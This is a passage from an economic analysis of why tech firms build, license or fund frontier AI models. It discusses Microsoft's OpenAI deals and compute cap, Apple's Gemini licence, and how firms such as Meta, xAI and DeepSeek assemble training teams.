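Owning shares in a rival developer also reduces a firm's incentive to compete with it, even without a contract that forbids competition. If the incumbent owned 27% of the entrant, it would receive 13.5 of the entrant's 50, so losing the contest would leave it with 73.5 instead of 60. Its gain from winning would fall from 70 to 56.5. At 40%, the gain would be 50, and the incumbent would no longer have a stronger incentive than the entrant.

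Google's search advertising gives it the clearest replacement problem, but it still runs one of the largest programmes. Its fear of losing search to a competitor probably outweighed its reluctance to disrupt that business itself.

### The value of waiting

A firm may also wait because it expects to know more later. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) treats the right to start an irreversible project as a kind of financial option. Starting the project uses up the option, so the firm should begin only when the project's value exceeds its cost by some margin.

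Suppose a programme costs 20 and has an even chance of being worth 50 or nothing. If the firm starts now, it expects to gain 25 − 20 = 5. If it waits a year and learns which case it is in, it can spend the 20 only in the good case, and expects to gain half of 30, or 15. A late programme may be worth less, but in this example the firm should still wait unless the delay would take more than 20 off the value of success.

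Other developers' spending makes waiting more attractive, because they pay for the failed experiments, some of them publish their methods, and the price of using a given level of AI falls. But a firm that waits can lose the option to build: it may learn that a technology works and have no team that knows how to build it. Keeping such a team can be enough to justify the cost of a small programme, even if its models are not good enough to sell.

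### Depending on a supplier

Licensing lets a firm wait while still offering AI to its customers, but it can leave the firm dependent on its supplier. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) describes how, once a buyer has adapted its business to one supplier, that supplier can use a renegotiation to raise its price by almost as much as it would cost the buyer to switch.

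Developers sell access to AI models in similar ways, which makes switching between them easier, but a firm that tests and tunes its products around one model has to repeat much of that work with another. The supplier may also sell the same model to the firm's rivals, start competing for its customers, or run short of computing capacity.

An in-house model limits what a supplier can charge. Suppose an outside model is worth 100 a year to a firm, while its own weaker model is worth 80 and costs 15 to train and run. The firm can get 80 − 15 = 65 without the supplier, so it will refuse to pay more than 35 for the better model. Without its own model or a second supplier, it might have to pay close to 100. A firm can therefore have good reason to train models that are nearly as good as the best. Amazon reduces the same risk by holding stakes in two competing developers.

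### Microsoft's decision to back OpenAI

The best evidence of why Microsoft turned to OpenAI is *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), an email exchange. It became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google, according to Engadget's *Microsoft's OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy*. On 12 June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he had been wrong to dismiss the work of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain as a contest over game-playing stunts. He changed his mind when those labs used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

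Scott gave the example of BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters. Microsoft knew the design but needed about six months to train its own copy because its infrastructure was not good enough. Google had already had the model for at least six months before Microsoft began, so it had a year to put BERT into products and move on to larger models. Scott reported that one measure of how well Google Search answered questions had risen by ten percentage points because of models like BERT.

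He wrote that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale". He said the company had strong machine-learning staff, but its core deep-learning teams were very small and their ambitions had been limited. Even with more resources, they would have to learn to work at a larger scale. The same day, Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the finance chief, and told her it explained why he wanted "to do this".

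Scott's email is better evidence than later interviews because he wrote it privately, years before any dispute. But he was arguing for a deal, so he had an incentive to stress how far behind Microsoft was. Much of the email is still redacted, and the hidden parts may contain other reasons for the deal.

The email fits pre-emption because Microsoft feared that a rival would get the technology first and had the money to respond. But Microsoft could not respond in time by itself, so it paid another developer. Quartz (2026) lists investments of $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023.

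Nadella described the drawbacks of this choice in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to GeekWire, he called the investment a "one-way door". Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so it had to take scarce computing power away from its own AI teams. He also testified that Microsoft was outsourcing much of its core intellectual property and becoming heavily dependent on OpenAI. To limit the risk, he wanted Microsoft to have rights to what OpenAI developed and to keep building its own skills.

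In an email from April 2022, well before Microsoft's largest payment to OpenAI, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had bought the operating system for its personal computer from Microsoft in the early 1980s, and most of the profit in personal computing later went to Microsoft.

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was only partly the huge financial hedge that The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM'* describes. A hedge protects a firm if its main plan fails, but Microsoft gave up part of its main plan to make this investment. The investment protected Microsoft against Google but increased its exposure to OpenAI, which was the danger Nadella described in the email.

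Microsoft's investment in OpenAI has done extremely well on paper. GeekWire reports that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on $13 billion, with a 20% annual increase from 2025 that could roughly double the total within four years. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero. By October 2025, Microsoft (2025) valued its stake of about 27% at roughly $135 billion, around ten times what it had invested. Microsoft could not plausibly have earned that much by then from its own programme, given where Scott thought the company stood in 2019.

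### The limit on Microsoft's own work

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI restricted Microsoft's research, but neither the wording of the clause nor the size of the cap appears to be public, so outsiders have to infer the terms from later accounts.

| Term | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft could not pursue AGI itself | Microsoft's 2025 announcement listed the freedom to do so as a change | Strong |
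| Microsoft could not train a model above a set amount of computing | Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, discussed the limit in an interview | Strong, but the amount is unknown |
| The ban on AGI ran until 2030 | Unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal | Moderate |

In an interview for *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Suleyman called the cap on model size "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. Goldman and Kahn describe the cap's unit, FLOPS, as calculations per second, but the cap makes more sense as a total number of calculations over the training run, because a limit per second would only have made Microsoft train more slowly. The Decoder relayed the Wall Street Journal's report of the 2030 date.

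It is also unclear whether the ban covered research or only the finished system. Goldman and Kahn write that Microsoft could not pursue its own AGI research, while the Journal's sources described a ban on developing AGI. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) reports that Microsoft had agreed not to "pursue" AGI, which could mean either. A ban on only the finished system would still have allowed Microsoft to do a great deal of research.

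The contract still allowed sizeable models. Storyboard18 (2025) describes Microsoft as supplying computing power, refining OpenAI's models and developing only smaller ones of its own. In 2024 The Information reported that Microsoft was working on MAI-1, a model with roughly 500 billion parameters, compared with more than a trillion for OpenAI's GPT-4. MAI-1 was much larger than the open models Microsoft had trained before. Its parameter count does not show where the cap was, because the computing needed also depends on how much data a developer uses and how many parameters are active at once.

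The restriction probably limited Microsoft little at first. In 2019 the company took six months to copy a model with 340 million parameters, so it was promising not to build something it could not have built anyway. The restriction became a serious constraint later, once Microsoft had the infrastructure and had brought in Suleyman and much of his team from the start-up Inflection in March 2024. Firms that accept such a clause before they have the capability to build AGI may still be bound by it after they develop that capability.

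### The right to build

Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms on 28 October 2025. Microsoft could now pursue AGI "alone or in partnership with third parties". It also kept rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those made after AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to confirm any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

Under the one limit that remained, Microsoft's models are subject to compute thresholds if it uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI has declared AGI. Microsoft described these thresholds as much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so they would not have stopped it from catching up, but they may constrain it as training runs grow. They also give Microsoft a contractual reason, in addition to any scientific one, to train without OpenAI's technology.

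Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, although OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. OpenAI also gained the right to develop some products with other companies.

Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team nine days later. He told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft now had the best of both, because it could work on its own superintelligence and also work with OpenAI. Microsoft AI had already been working for about a year towards what he called self-sufficiency, and he expected it to take several more years to be fully on that path. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) treated the launch as an attempt to catch up, and reported that Suleyman was looking for more people who could do fundamental research. According to *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026), Ali Farhadi was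 leading the team by August 2026 and also described self-sufficiency as the long-term mission.

Microsoft's year of preparation suggests that its leaders had decided to build before the lawyers finished renegotiating the contract. They may have reopened it partly because of that decision.

In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement again. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032, but OpenAI can now sell its models through other cloud companies. According to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue up to a cap, with payments guaranteed only until 2030. GeekWire relayed a report that the cap is $38 billion. The payments no longer depend on how far OpenAI's technology has advanced, so OpenAI cannot end them by reaching AGI.

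The Next Web argues that Microsoft would have given up exclusivity only if it no longer needed it. Microsoft's own models at the time gave only weak support to that claim. A simpler explanation is that both sides gained, because OpenAI wanted to reach customers on other clouds and Microsoft wanted income that did not depend on a dispute over what counts as AGI. Either way, Microsoft's rivals can now sell the same OpenAI models, which gives Microsoft another reason to have models that only it controls.

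### What Microsoft has built

Exame reports that MAI-Base-2, the base model Microsoft announced in October 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active at a time. Microsoft trained it on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, an assumed figure, the run took about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. This is roughly eight times as many as were used to pre-train the base model behind MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft had released only four months earlier.

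In November Microsoft released seven more models, mostly for specific tasks such as coding, security, images and speech. The announcement, *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (Microsoft AI, 2026), emphasises price as much as quality. Exame, TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2* and Mint published other claims, with Mint relaying a Business Insider report of a staff meeting. All the performance figures below come from Microsoft.

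| When | Microsoft's claim | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | MAI-Code-1-Flash is comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the commonest Excel tasks and costs much less (Exame) | Covers common tasks in one product |
| October 2026 | Pre-training MAI-Base-2 was 4 to 12 times as efficient as pre-training DeepSeek V4 Pro Base (TecnoAndroid) | Very wide range |
| October 2026 | Its base model is stronger than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter of the compute (Mint) | Private tests, reported second-hand |
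| November 2026 | MAI Code 2 has 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's coding quality at about 40% of the price, and 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's at 5% (Microsoft AI) | Microsoft chose the benchmarks |
| November 2026 | MAI Cyber 2 Flash beats GPT-6 Astra at under 2% of the cost per task (Microsoft AI) | One security benchmark |

The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is the hardest to check because, according to Mint, Microsoft used technical information it held about OpenAI's models, which few outsiders could have. Suleyman was speaking to his own staff, and Microsoft declined to comment. The tests measured only how well the models predict patterns in information, and later training can greatly change how models compare. OpenAI had also moved on to newer models by then. The DeepSeek figure Suleyman gave at the meeting, 12 times less computation, was the top of the published range.

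A claim that one model reaches a certain percentage of another's quality is easy to misread. Two models can get nearly the same score on a test because both solve the ordinary problems, even if one is much better at the hard problems that customers would pay extra to solve. The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* says that promotional discounts may explain some of the price difference and that Microsoft is still working on a general-purpose frontier model.

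Even so, Microsoft can already replace outside models in some of its own products, which gives it most of what it needs to bargain with suppliers. It has started putting its own models into Excel, Outlook and GitHub Copilot. According to Exame, Nadella told investors in July that every model is replaceable, and he presented this partly as a way to keep services running when Microsoft changes supplier.

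This makes Microsoft's long-term commitment to AGI harder to judge. Cheap specialised models would make sense for a company that only wanted lower bills. A 2.8-trillion-parameter base model is far more than such a company would need, although Microsoft also plans to license it to trusted partners.

### Apple's licence from Google

Apple has taken a different route, and most of the evidence about its reasons comes from reporters' unnamed sources. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that Craig Federighi, the head of software, had been reluctant to make large investments in AI. A month earlier, The New York Times reported that Tim Cook, then chief executive, had approved an increase in spending on AI chips in 2023, but that Apple's finance chief later reduced the increase.

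In 2024 Apple promised a version of its assistant, Siri, that could use personal information from a customer's phone and act inside apps. John Giannandrea, the head of AI, could not finish these features on time, according to the German article *Apple-Chef Ternus macht Druck*. In March 2025 Apple gave Siri to Mike Rockwell, who had led its Vision Pro headset. Giannandrea left at the end of that year and Federighi took over all of Apple's AI work (Rechsteiner 2026, *Bericht*), although he was known for doubting AI.

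Apple now pays Google roughly $1 billion a year to use its Gemini models in Siri, according to PYMNTS. OhMyGeek!'s *El nuevo CEO de Apple exige apurar la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the features Apple promised in 2024 arrived only with the Google deal and iOS 27, the iPhone software released in 2026. Siri can now search a customer's photos, emails, messages and calendar.

Apple also has to pay for computing on top of the licence fee. On his last earnings call as chief executive, Tim Cook told investors that Apple did not have "a complete plan" for the computing it would need once people started using the new Siri. Apple has said that more than two billion of its devices are in use. If the new Siri ran on a billion of them and each used $1 of computing a year, Apple would spend an extra $1 billion a year, the same amount it pays Google.

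John Ternus succeeded Cook on 1 September 2026. In November, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported that Ternus had met Federighi privately and pressed him to speed up Apple's software plans. Infobae's *El CEO de Apple exigiría al jefe de software una estrategia* (2026) gives the fullest summary. Ternus reportedly wants Siri to become an agent, meaning software that can carry out a whole task without constant supervision. He is said to be frustrated that Apple treats AI less urgently than its competitors do.

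Gurman described Federighi as an AI sceptic who worries about privacy, security, jobs and the effects on society. Some employees complained that he is closely involved in technical decisions and argues so well that other people's ideas rarely get far. Federighi also prefers to plan 12 to 18 months ahead, while Apple's hardware teams plan over several years. Such a short horizon would make a frontier AGI programme very hard to run, because it needs chips and staff for years before anyone knows what product it will produce.

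Infobae, Rechsteiner, OhMyGeek! and the German article all rely on the same newsletter, so their agreement does not confirm the newsletter's account. Ternus's public remarks were milder. On an earnings call, he called agents promising tools but said Apple wanted customers to understand what they were giving an agent access to.

Even if the report is accurate, Ternus was asking for a better assistant. He does not ask for a frontier model or AGI in any of these accounts. Apple could meet his demand by buying more from Google, so his impatience is not evidence that Apple is about to start a programme.

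### Choice or inability

Apple may have been right to license a model. PYMNTS reports that Apple's rivals are each spending more than $100 billion on AI infrastructure, about a hundred times the licence fee. Much of that spending serves the rivals' other businesses, so the comparison overstates Apple's saving. Still, Apple got a model good enough for Siri for much less than a serious programme would cost. If models keep getting cheaper and more alike, the company that makes the phone may keep most of the profit.

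Apple also has more bargaining power than most buyers. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Apple had also tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it had other possible suppliers. Google depends on Apple as well. Evidence from the antitrust case showed that Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari. With that much at stake, Google has a reason not to exploit a licence worth $1 billion.

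AppleInsider's *Apple leadership may have differing views on AI strategy* (2026) supports the idea of a deliberate choice, since it finds that Apple has seemingly kept to the strategy Giannandrea set almost a decade ago. But Apple could also have kept that strategy because nobody managed to change it.

The order of events is the main evidence that Apple could not build what it wanted. It promised the Siri features, missed its deadline, replaced the people in charge and only then delivered the features with Google's help. If Apple had planned all along to license a model, it would have had little reason to announce the features before it had one that could support them, and so risk the embarrassing public delay that followed.

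But Apple's failure to finish an assistant on time is weak evidence that it could not train a frontier model, which is a different job and one it never seriously attempted. If the reports about chips and Federighi's doubts are right, Apple's leaders chose years earlier not to spend heavily on AI, and that choice was largely why the company lacked the models it needed by 2024. The licence was a good way out of a position its leaders had not meant to be in.

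Whether Apple was wise to license Google's models depends on what happens when the licence comes up for renewal. Google makes Android, which competes with the iPhone, so it could keep its best models for its own phones or raise the price. Apple could probably switch to another supplier within months if several still offered comparable models. Building its own model would take far longer. Microsoft had experienced staff and one of the world's largest cloud businesses when it began working towards self-sufficiency in AI around late 2024, but two years later it was still working on a general-purpose frontier model.

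## How a firm assembles a capable team

A firm that wants to train its own models can rent computing power, but it can't rent a team able to train a frontier model. In June 2026 Reflection, a start-up still training its models, agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business $150 million a month for chips in the Colossus 2 data centre, some of them available immediately, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026). To get a team, a firm has to hire one, take one over from another developer or train its own, and any of these can fail even when the firm has plenty of money.

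### What the team does

A capable team includes some frontier-experienced staff, who have already helped train a leading model. Its work divides roughly into six jobs:

| Job | What these people do |
|---|---|
| Research leads | Choose which ideas to test, and decide when to commit the chips to a large run |
| Pre-training | Design the model and use small experiments to predict how a large one will behave |
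| Data | Collect, filter and mix text and code, and create new examples |
| Reinforcement learning | Give the base model tasks, score its attempts and adjust it so that successful behaviour becomes more likely |
| Infrastructure | Keep thousands of chips working together and recover quickly when some fail |
| Evaluation | Build tests that show whether a change really improved the model |

A mistake in one job can spoil the work done in others. Bad data can waste weeks of pre-training, and bad tests can cause the research leads to pick the wrong design. The economist Michael Kremer analysed work like this in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the small part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

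Suppose a training run succeeds only if all six jobs go well, and each has a 90% chance of going well. The run then has a 0.9⁶, or 53%, chance of success. If one group is weak and its job has only a 50% chance of going well, the run's chance falls to 30%.

The same arithmetic shows why good researchers want good colleagues. Replacing the weak group with a strong one adds 24 percentage points if the other five groups are strong, but only about one point if they are also at 50%. These figures are invented, and real teams can recover from many mistakes, but a firm probably can't make up for a missing group by paying the others more. Microsoft's slow copying of Google's BERT showed that its weak group in 2019 was infrastructure.

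### How many people it takes

Contributor lists in technical reports are the best public evidence on team size. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) counted 197 authors for DeepSeek-V3, a December 2024 model that came close to the best closed models. Of these, 148 worked in research and engineering, 30 in data annotation and 17 in business and compliance, and two had mixed roles. They also counted 265 authors for the safety report on OpenAI's o1 model.

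Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 names more than 3,000 people, about 15 times as many as DeepSeek credits. Google is unlikely to have needed that many more people to train a model, so much of the difference must come from whom each company chooses to credit.

Some author lists overcount the team because they include people who did not train the model. The author list in *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has a section for business and compliance staff. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026) lists Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind.

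Adding up the groups on a list can also count people twice. In *K2-Horizon*, a report on a family of open-source models, Han, Jia and colleagues (2026) name 11 core contributors for pre-training data, 17 for data used in the middle stage of training and 30 for post-training data. Those 58 entries cover only 35 people, and one person led both the pre-training and middle-stage work.

A paper's contributor list may also include people who have left. *Seed-Coder* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025), which describes a small programming model from ByteDance, lists fewer than 30 contributors and marks eight of them as having left.

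Other author lists undercount the team. DeepSeek's first paper had 86 authors, but Zegart and Johnston found that it separately named another 53 people, mostly for data annotation. Forty of those 53 became authors of later papers. *Olmo 3* (Bhagia, Rangapur and colleagues, 2025) limited authorship to people who contributed directly to the models, related materials and release. A rule like that can leave out outside contractors and staff who keep the data centre running.

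Contributor lists are least useful for identifying the most important people. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Lu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges well over 100 contributors in random order, including Ruoming Pang, who ran Apple's foundation-model team. Bloomberg reported that Meta hired him the month the paper came out, with a package worth more than $200 million.

A firm could probably start with 100 to 200 technical staff, of whom a few dozen carry most of the knowledge from one model to the next. The best evidence comes from DeepSeek, where only 31 people were credited on all five papers that Zegart and Johnston studied. DeepSeek named 18 of the 194 contributors to R1, its reasoning model, as core contributors. Olmo 3, a smaller project at a non-profit institute, had five people in technical leadership, 14 working on the model's design and training, and 16 on post-training.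 Its models were well behind the frontier, so those numbers are closer to a minimum.

### Hiring people one at a time

In mid-2025 Mark Zuckerberg set out to hire about 50 researchers and engineers for Meta's new superintelligence laboratory, and Bloomberg reported that he approached many of them himself. A memo he wrote in June named 11 recruits, including some who had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By August the laboratory had hired more than 50 people, according to The Wall Street Journal.

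Meta's pay offers attracted more attention than the people it recruited. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior recruits could expect such sums. Both had a reason to slant their accounts, because Altman wanted to keep his staff and Meta wanted to avoid raising everyone's expectations.

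Meta could afford even the high figure. If 50 people each received $100 million over four years, Meta would pay $1.25 billion a year, less than 1% of its estimated capital spending for 2026. Zuckerberg made a similar argument in a July 2025 interview with The Information, saying that a company spending so much on computing should do whatever it takes to get the best 50 to 70 researchers.

Meta released the laboratory's first model in April 2026, ten months after setting it up, and added a new family of open models and an assistant, Muse, in September. That was quick, but Meta already had the chips, the data and hundreds of people who had worked on its Llama models. A firm without these could not expect to match that speed. The hiring also did not put Meta clearly in the lead, since investors still saw it as lagging in 2026.

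Wired reported that two recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, left Meta and returned to OpenAI after less than a month. Putting highly paid newcomers in charge also changed Meta for existing staff, and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, left later that year.

Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, joined Meta in October 2025 and was leaving by September 2026. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said he had delayed his departure until Muse was released. His reasons for leaving are unknown. Meta was still recruiting at that level, though. A few weeks earlier it had hired Luke Metz, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, then Thinking Machines, then OpenAI again (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*).

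In a year, an experienced person can help finish a model and teach colleagues how they did it. But a firm that expects people to leave after a year must keep hiring, so it must still attract recruits after the excitement of the launch has faded.

### Licence-and-hire deals

A large firm can recruit many people at once through a licence-and-hire deal, in which it hires a start-up's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. The licence fee gives the start-up's investors some of their money back, so they have less reason to object. Staff can change employers in days, whereas an ordinary acquisition, such as Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014, can take months to clear a merger review.

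Microsoft made the best-known deal, with Inflection, a start-up that had trained its own large model and built a chatbot called Pi. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, its chief scientist, Karén Simonyan, and several of its top engineers and researchers. Most of the start-up's roughly 70 staff followed, according to press reports. The deal cost $650 million, according to the trade site MSPoweruser (*UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds*). That is about $9 million for each of the 70, although part of the money was for a licence to Inflection's technology.

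Amazon followed in June 2024 with Adept, a start-up building software agents. Amazon hired David Luan, the chief executive, along with other founders and staff. Press reports put the licence fee at about $330 million. Two months later Google rehired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, from Character.AI, a chatbot company he had co-founded after leaving Google in 2021. He became one of the technical leaders of Gemini.

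Axios estimated that Google paid more than $2 billion to hire Shazeer and part of his team. He left for OpenAI in June 2026, after about 22 months. That is more than $90 million for each month he stayed, though the price also covered the other recruits and the technology. The deal may still have been worth it, because those months were important for Gemini.

Meta's deal with Scale AI in June 2025 took a different form, with Meta paying $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, without voting rights. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to run its new laboratory. Scale prepared training data for other developers and had not trained a frontier model, so Meta got a leader and knowledge of one of the six jobs, and had to find the rest of the team elsewhere.

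### How regulators have responded

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) made the clearest ruling on the Inflection deal, deciding in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* that it counted as a merger under British law. The law firm Bird & Bird explains in *When does the hiring of another company's staff require merger control approval* that Microsoft had acquired the team's "collective know-how", which the CMA thought might by itself count as a business.

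That reasoning gives the CMA power over future deals of this kind, but the CMA cleared this one. It saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition, as ABC News' *UK competition watchdog clears Microsoft's hiring of AI startup's core staff* reported. The inquiry opened on 16 July 2024 and the clearance came on 4 September, according to the CMA's case page, *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024). By then Microsoft had employed the team for more than five months.

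Germany's cartel office also considered the deal a merger in substance, but said Inflection did too little business in Germany for the office to act. The press has reported US antitrust inquiries into the Inflection, Adept and Character.AI deals. No authority is publicly known to have blocked or reversed any of these deals. So far, regulators have added some legal risk to this route but little delay.

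### Founding a laboratory from nothing

Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023 with 11 co-founders, most of them from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The company released its first model, Grok-1, that November, and in xAI's own tests it beat the model behind the original ChatGPT but not GPT-4. Grok 3, released in February 2025, reached the top of LMArena, so xAI took about 19 months from its announcement to produce a model near the best.

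Unlike an established firm, a new laboratory can offer recruits a founder's share of the company and the chance to design the training system without working around an old one. Musk's wealth and reputation for building things quickly made this offer believable, and few other founders could have promised as much computing power.

The 11 co-founders had all left xAI by the end of March 2026, according to press reports. Kyle Kosic left in 2024, Christian Szegedy and Igor Babuschkin in 2025, and Greg Yang in January 2026. SpaceX bought xAI in early February, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, and Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba announced their departures about a week later.

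Musk said that reorganising xAI had meant parting with some people, so not everyone left by choice. He also said that the company had not been built properly the first time and needed rebuilding. The programme has continued without its founding team, which suggests that enough knowledge had spread to other staff, or that Musk could hire replacements. But a firm that copies xAI's method should plan for a second team within three years.

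### Training young staff

DeepSeek started in the same month that Musk announced xAI, and took nearly the opposite approach to hiring. In a 2023 interview with Waves, a Chinese business publication, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued that a company with short-term goals should hire experienced people, but that ability, creativity and enthusiasm matter more over a longer period. In a second interview with Waves in 2024, he said that the people behind DeepSeek-V2 were mostly recent graduates, doctoral students on internships and others a few years out of university, and that none had returned from overseas.

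Zegart and Johnston dispute the idea that the team was inexperienced. They matched 211 of DeepSeek's 223 authors to OpenAlex, a public database of research, and compared them with the authors of OpenAI's o1 report:

| Median per person | All DeepSeek authors | The 31 on every paper | OpenAI o1 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | 24 | 51 | 16 |
| Citations | 249 | 501 | 338 |
| h-index | 7 | 10 | 6 |

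A person's h-index is the largest number h such that h of their publications have at least h citations each. DeepSeek's central group had a stronger publishing record than OpenAI's typical author by these measures.

Publications are a poor measure of experience in training models, though, and the matching of authors to database records looks unreliable. The database lists Pfizer, Amgen and Boston Children's Hospital among the authors' employers, which suggests that it has mixed up people who share a name. It also shows Liang moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although public accounts place his university years and his businesses in China. Such errors would make the team look more published and more international than it was, so Liang's description may be more accurate than the study implies.

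This problem does not change the study's main finding. Of 201 authors with known affiliations, 111 had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions, and name errors would tend to make that number too low. The share was similar, 145 of 271, in a June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution that covers seven papers and 356 authors. The median author's citations rose from 249 to 681 between the two studies, partly because other researchers had often cited DeepSeek's own papers, so many of these people later looked experienced because of work they had done at DeepSeek.

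The update also finds that 31 people appear on all seven papers, but this doesn't show that they all stayed, because DeepSeek still credits people after they leave. The DeepSeek-V4 report marks at least three of the 31 as departed: Bingxuan Wang, Chong Ruan and Daya Guo, who was also a core contributor to R1. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) marks two more authors, Chengda Lu and Guanting Chen, as departed, although the V4 report marked neither.

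Young staff still need to practise by training models. DeepSeek published its first language-model paper in January 2024 and trained two larger models within the year, so its team learned from several complete runs. Its parent hedge fund had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before DeepSeek existed. A firm that hired the same graduates but had no chips to spare for imperfect models could teach them much less.

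### The routes compared

The table gives reported prices and measures time from the hiring or announcement. The models differ in quality, so the times are only a rough guide.

| Case | Reported price | Time to a model | How long key people stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, individual hiring | Over $100m for some people | 10 months, with an existing base | Some under a month; Tulloch about 11 months |
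| Microsoft and Inflection | $650m | 17 months to MAI-1-preview, which ranked 13th | Suleyman still there after 31 months |
| Amazon and Adept | About $330m | Unclear, as Amazon had other teams | Luan under two years, according to press reports |
| Google and Character.AI | Over $2bn | Gemini already existed | Shazeer about 22 months |
| Meta and Scale | $14.3bn for 49% | Same laboratory as Meta's other recruits | Wang still there after 17 months |
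| xAI, from nothing | No separate figure | 19 months to Grok 3 | All 11 co-founders gone within three years |
| DeepSeek, young staff | No public figure | 17 months to V3 | At least three of the central 31 gone by V4 |

DeepSeek hired recent graduates and xAI hired veterans, but both took about a year and a half to get close to the leading models. These are only two cases, and DeepSeek had a head start from its parent's earlier work, but they give little support to the idea that a firm must hire famous researchers.

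After the Inflection deal, Microsoft took about as long to produce a much weaker model. Its OpenAI contract still capped its compute, so this is weak evidence about the quality of the team it had hired.

### Why recruits wait for each other

Money can fail to produce a team because recruits care who else will be there. Suppose 100 researchers have an offer from the same firm. Staying in their present jobs is worth 10 to each of them. Joining is worth 6, plus 0.1 for each other person who joins. If n others join, joining is the better choice when

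6 + 0.1 × n > 10, or equivalently n > 40

The same offer to the same 100 researchers can produce a full team or no team, depending on what each expects the others to do. A researcher who expects nobody else to join values joining at 6 and staying at 10, and so stays. If all 100 think this way, nobody joins. Joining is worth 15.9 to a researcher who expects the other 99 to join, so that researcher accepts.

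If the firm raises pay by 3, joining is worth 9 + 0.1 × n, which makes it the better choice once more than 10 others join. Recruits now need much less confidence that others will join, but they still need some, because a person who joins alone gets only 9. To attract people who expect to be alone, the firm would have to raise everybody's pay by more than 4, at a total cost of over 400.

A firm spends less if it pays extra only to the first recruits. The first needs about 4 above the basic offer, the second needs 3.9 because one colleague has already joined, and so on down to 0.1 for the fortieth. These extra payments total 82, plus a token amount to break ties, and the remaining recruits then join for the basic offer. This is a plausible reason for a firm to pay a few people far more than their own work is worth.

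A well-known researcher can replace several of those early recruits. Suppose each famous hire, recruited from outside the 100, is worth as much to the others as five ordinary colleagues, or 0.5. Nine famous hires then make joining worth 6 + 4.5 = 10.5, even to someone who expects nobody else to join. If the firm also raises pay by 3, it needs only three famous hires.

Licence-and-hire deals also avoid the problem of recruits waiting to see who else will join, because a group that already works together moves on the same day. When most of Inflection's staff went to Microsoft, they knew who their colleagues would be.

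Departures can also lead to more departures. If 45 people have joined at the original pay, each has 44 colleagues and gets 10.4. If five leave, the remaining 40 each have 39 colleagues and get 9.9, so they would rather leave too. Axios notes that one or two important hires can attract others and that a major departure can set off more. Bloomberg reported that several members of Pang's team followed him from Apple to Meta.

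Real recruits differ more than these do, and a larger team is not always better. Zuckerberg said in the July interview that the researchers he spoke to wanted as few people as possible reporting to them and as many chips as possible. Beyond some size, adding researchers may mostly increase competition for those chips.

### Amazon's hiring problem

Amazon had plenty of money and a famous name, but its human-resources staff still listed three obstacles to hiring people for generative AI in an internal document from late 2024: pay, location and the belief that Amazon was behind in the field. Business Insider reported on the document in August 2025. Amazon disputed Business Insider's conclusions and said it continued to attract excellent people.

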